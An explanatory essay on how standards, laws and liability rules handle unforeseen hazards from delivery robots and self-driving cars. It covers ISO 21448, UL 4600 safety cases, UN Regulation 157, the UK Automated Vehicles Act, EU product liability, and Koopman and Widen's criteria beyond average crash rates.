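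ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for harm that occurs without a malfunction, is based on the assumption that no list of situations is complete. It classifies situations by whether anyone has identified them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. The examples here are for the delivery robot.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A shallow puddle that the robot can cross | Wet leaves that hide the edge of the kerb |
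| Unknown | A carnival float that the designers never considered but that causes no trouble | A flood that leaves one dry strip, with the robot on it |

Designers deal with known hazardous situations by changing the system or restricting its use. They look for unknown ones through long and varied testing, and deal with those they find in the same way. They may release the system when they can argue that the remaining risk is below an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour.

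Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, note that what counts as an unreasonable risk depends on how much risk the organisation is willing to accept. The standard therefore doesn't require anyone to foresee every hazard, but someone has to set a numerical limit on acceptable risk and then show that the risk from unknown hazards stays below it.

How can anyone estimate the risk from situations that nobody has thought of? The wartime codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a method that helps a little. If a company has made N observations and sorted them into kinds, the chance that the next one will be of a new kind is roughly

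p ≈ n₁ / N

where n₁ is the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once. Suppose a delivery company has recorded 10,000 unplanned stops, and 40 causes occurred only once. The next stop then has about a 0.4% chance of having a new cause. If the fleet makes 500 such stops a day, the company should expect about two new causes daily, which suggests that it has not finished learning about its pavements.

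The estimate doesn't measure how dangerous the new causes will be, and it changes with how finely people sort the old ones. It also covers only situations in which the robot stopped, so it misses cases such as a robot driving straight through police tape.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case. It defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that makes "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" for a particular use in a particular environment. The idea dates from British rules for chemical plants in the 1980s. A company starts with a broad claim, such as that the robot is safe enough to deliver parcels in this town, and splits it into smaller claims until test results, analyses or inspections can support each one directly. UL 4600 also includes long lists of matters to consider, but these are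 reminders and are not exhaustive.

Wagner and Carlan distinguish a valid argument, whose premises would support its conclusion if true, from a sound one, whose premises are also true. A safety case that is sound when approved can become unsound when the town where the robot operates changes. They therefore give each claim a safety performance indicator, a measurement meant to show that the claim may be false.

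For the delivery robot, one claim might be that it never blocks a pavement for more than two minutes while people are trying to pass. The company tests this before launch and counts exceptions afterwards. Once the robot has stood on the dry strip for 20 minutes, the indicator shows that the claim is false, even if no engineer ever considered a burst water main. Unlike a list of hazards, this claim covers every cause of blockage, including causes nobody has imagined, but it helps only if somebody thought to make it.

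A similar claim about remote staff, for instance that they answer 99% of requests within a minute, would probably have proved false in the San Francisco blackout well before Waymo suspended its service. Wagner and Carlan suggest that when a claim proves false, a company may be justified in grounding the fleet while engineers find the cause. They also reject the argument that a company may launch with low quality because later updates will fix the bugs.

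A weakness of safety cases is that the company writes the argument about its own product, so it may collect evidence for what it already believes. UL 4600 provides for independent assessment, and a safety case at least makes definite claims that an outsider can challenge.

American law does not require any of this. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, point out that American carmakers certify their own vehicles, that no regulator approves a car before its release, and that the industry does not have to follow its own safety standards. They find this last point remarkable because other industries whose products can kill people must follow theirs. In response to companies' frequent complaint that standards stifle innovation, they argue that these standards leave the choice of technology open and only require companies to analyse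 and address hazards.

### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that will bring automated vehicles to a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make the roads safer than they would be without automated vehicles. In 2025 the government set a target of putting the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027.

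In British law, a driver commits the offence of careless driving by falling below what people would expect of a competent and careful driver. Courts have applied this test to many kinds of behaviour that no statute describes. That is a good reason to prefer a standard to a list, because Parliament doesn't have to mention police tape, traffic breaks or burst water mains, and the standard still applies when something new appears on the road. Article 5 of the Dutch traffic law, which forbids endangering or impeding others, is similarly general.

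The Act is meant for road vehicles, but a similar standard for pavements could require a delivery robot to be as safe as a careful and competent person pushing a handcart. That person would see the man in the wheelchair coming and back off the dry strip within seconds. The standard would clearly and correctly require the robot to do the same, even without a specific rule about water.

A court judging one incident can ask what a careful driver would have done. Testing a robot vehicle against that standard before anyone has been hurt is much harder, because engineers must answer the question for every situation the vehicle might meet and express the answers in numbers to use them in a computer simulation.

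The guidance in UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, describes a competent and careful driver for a few motorway situations. An automated car should avoid any collision that this model driver would have avoided. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and a further 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7.6 m/s². At 60 km/h, this driver needs about 42 m to stop.

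This is clear and fair, and test engineers can use it. But the numbers have reduced the open standard to a list of specified situations. The driver model specifies how to brake for a car that cuts in, but it does not cover a flooded road or an officer who disappears behind a lorry. UN negotiators have also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, with a vote planned for June 2026. It relies more on safety cases, audits of the manufacturer and monitoring in service, which suggests that the negotiators did not expect tests alone to be enough.

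"Level of safety" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the vehicle must be as safe as a careful driver in each situation, or only on average. A fleet that has very few ordinary crashes but regularly passes stopped school buses would meet only the second standard. According to Koopman and Widen, the Law Commission, whose 2022 report led to the Act, also recommended that automated vehicles should not shift risk onto vulnerable groups. A standard based only on average safety would not prevent such a shift.

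### Paying afterwards

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, requires a manufacturer to pay for harm caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. A product is defective if it does not provide "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Software now counts as a product, and a court must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale when deciding whether it is defective. The directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, so robots sold earlier stay under the 1985 directive.

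The man in the wheelchair would have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused his injury. The robot's maker has most of the evidence, so the Directive lets a court order the maker to disclose it and presume a defect if the maker refuses. Under the Directive, whether the robot is defective depends on the safety people are entitled to expect, rather than on a list of hazards like the one in the Machinery Regulation. People are probably entitled to expect that a delivery robot will not stand for 20 minutes in the only place where a wheelchair can pass.

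The Directive gives manufacturers a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The defence would fail for a flood, because floods are well known and any competent test team could have tried one. It might succeed for an event as strange as Waismann's giant cat, in countries that allow the defence, and the victim would then bear the loss. So even a law applied after the event, with full knowledge of what happened, does not necessarily make the manufacturer pay for every unforeseen case.

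In the United States, Koopman and Widen have proposed another way of deciding who pays. The law would find a "computer driver" negligent if it failed to take the care that a person of ordinary prudence would have taken in the same circumstances, and the manufacturer would be liable for that negligence. In their example, a car that is driving itself runs a red light and kills a pedestrian in a crosswalk while its licensed owner sleeps in a reclining seat, as the manufacturer's advertising invited. A human driver who did the same would almost certainly be found negligent. Koopman and Widen argue that the computer should be too, and that the police should not arrest the owner.

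Product liability would also cover such a crash, but a claim under American law can require an expensive inquiry into the software's design. A negligence claim starts from what the car did. After the Cruise crash in San Francisco, two long investigations were needed to explain why the software pulled over, but a court would need little time to decide that a careful driver who had just hit someone would have stayed in place and looked.

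The rule would also make it harder to blame the nearest human. Koopman and Widen use the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a design that protects a system's reputation at the expense of a person who had little chance of preventing the accident. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road at night in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had not been watching the road and that the company's safety culture had serious failings. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation, but prosecutors did not charge the company. The remote assistance agent who wrongly answered "No" on East Oltorf Street could easily have been in a similar position if the Waymo car had hit a child.

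Comparing a robot with a prudent human works less well when the robot does something no human does. In the San Francisco blackout, for example, each waiting car, considered alone, may have behaved prudently. To find negligence, a court would have to examine how the company ran its fleet. That is an ordinary question of corporate negligence and may be the better one to ask.

Both forms of liability apply only after someone is hurt, and each judgment settles only one set of facts. They help with unsettled cases mostly indirectly, by giving manufacturers a reason to look for such cases themselves, including those no regulator has listed. A manufacturer has that reason if it expects to pay for the harm when its robots mishandle floods, tape or plywood. The incentive is weaker if nobody knows who will have to pay. Koopman and Widen wrote in 2024 that American law was "anything but clear" about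 who is responsible for a computer's negligent driving.

### Fewer crashes on average, or several separate tests

All these laws eventually raise the question of how safe is safe enough. The industry's usual answer is that automated cars should crash less often than human drivers, and Waymo has strong evidence that its cars do. It compared 56.7 million driverless miles, driven up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo has since published updated figures.

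Koopman and Widen accept that automated cars should have fewer crashes than human drivers, which they call a positive risk balance, but deny that this is enough. One of their reasons is statistical. Americans have about one road death per 74 million miles. Over 56.7 million miles, average human drivers would be involved in about 0.8 deaths, and 46% of the time they would have none, so a fleet's record of no deaths over that distance is very weak evidence about its death rate. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below the human average, a fleet would need to drive about 222 million miles (3 × 74 million) without a death.

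This objection is weaker than it was in 2024, when robotaxi companies had each driven perhaps one to three million miles. Waymo was driving two million miles a week by autumn 2025, and at that rate it takes about two years to cover 222 million miles. But the software would change many times in those two years, and one bad update could cause a cluster of serious crashes before the company withdrew it.

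It is also hard to make a fair comparison with the human average. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest. The average also includes drunk drivers and many people driving old cars in snow. A robotaxi may look safer partly because it is new and avoids bad weather. Koopman and Widen also describe a "risk subsidy", in which automatic emergency braking makes a car much safer and the computer driver then makes it somewhat less safe. The car is still safer than average, but it would be safer still with a human driver and the emergency braking. An 85% gap leaves more room for such errors than the 10% improvement that some advocates have considered sufficient, and Waymo's comparison by city addresses part of the problem.

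The most serious objection to judging safety by averages is that they ignore who gets hurt and how. Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves road deaths, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. Hardly anyone would accept this, even with far fewer deaths overall. They also point out that courts do not excuse a homicide because the person responsible has saved a thousand other lives.

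They therefore propose six criteria, all of which a company should meet. The examples in the table are not theirs.

| Criterion | A problem it would catch |
|---|---|
| Fewer crashes than human drivers in comparable cars and conditions | A fleet that looks safe only because it stays at home when it snows |
| No shift of risk onto vulnerable people | Fewer injured passengers but more injured wheelchair users |
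| Almost no negligent driving, and good defensive driving | A car that passes a bus with its stop arm out |
| Compliance with the industry's safety standards | A company that tests on public roads without a proper hazard analysis |
| No unreasonable risk from any single behaviour | Pulling over when someone may be under the car |
| Attention to ethics and fairness, including openness | A company that keeps its figures on stopped cars confidential |

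The list includes defensive driving because a company could otherwise improve its record by blaming others. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that turned left at night in front of a speeding car, expecting it to turn off into a side street. When the car kept going straight, the robotaxi made an emergency stop in its lane, and they collided. A company might argue that the speeding driver was mainly at fault and leave the crash out of its figures. Koopman and Widen want every crash counted, whoever was to blame. They also want any analysis of a safety stop to include what may happen afterward, such as another vehicle hitting the stopped car or the car blocking an ambulance.

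They wrote this nearly two years before the San Francisco blackout, and said that a large power cut that disables traffic signals could affect hundreds of cars at once. They expected crashes, but the cars mostly blocked the streets instead. Comparisons of crash rates don't count blocked ambulances.

There is a good case for judging self-driving cars by their average safety, because every year that a safer technology stays off the roads, people die in crashes it would have prevented. Kalra and Groves made this argument against waiting for nearly perfect cars in a 2017 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. If Waymo's figures are roughly right, taking its whole fleet off the road because of its failures around school buses would probably lead to more injuries, since many passengers would travel in cars with human drivers. Koopman and Widen's criteria do not include a way to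 weigh failure on one criterion against great success on another.

Regulators can often avoid this choice by acting on one behaviour at a time. American recalls already work this way, and California kept Waymo off the freeways while letting it carry passengers in the city. Regulators can then use the average to help decide whether to allow the service at all, and the other criteria to help decide what it must fix or stop doing.

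Crash statistics would not capture the delivery robot's role, because the collision was between a bicycle and a wheelchair and the company could report no accident. Under Koopman and Widen's criteria, the company would have to explain why its robot stayed dry and left a man in a wheelchair to use the road.
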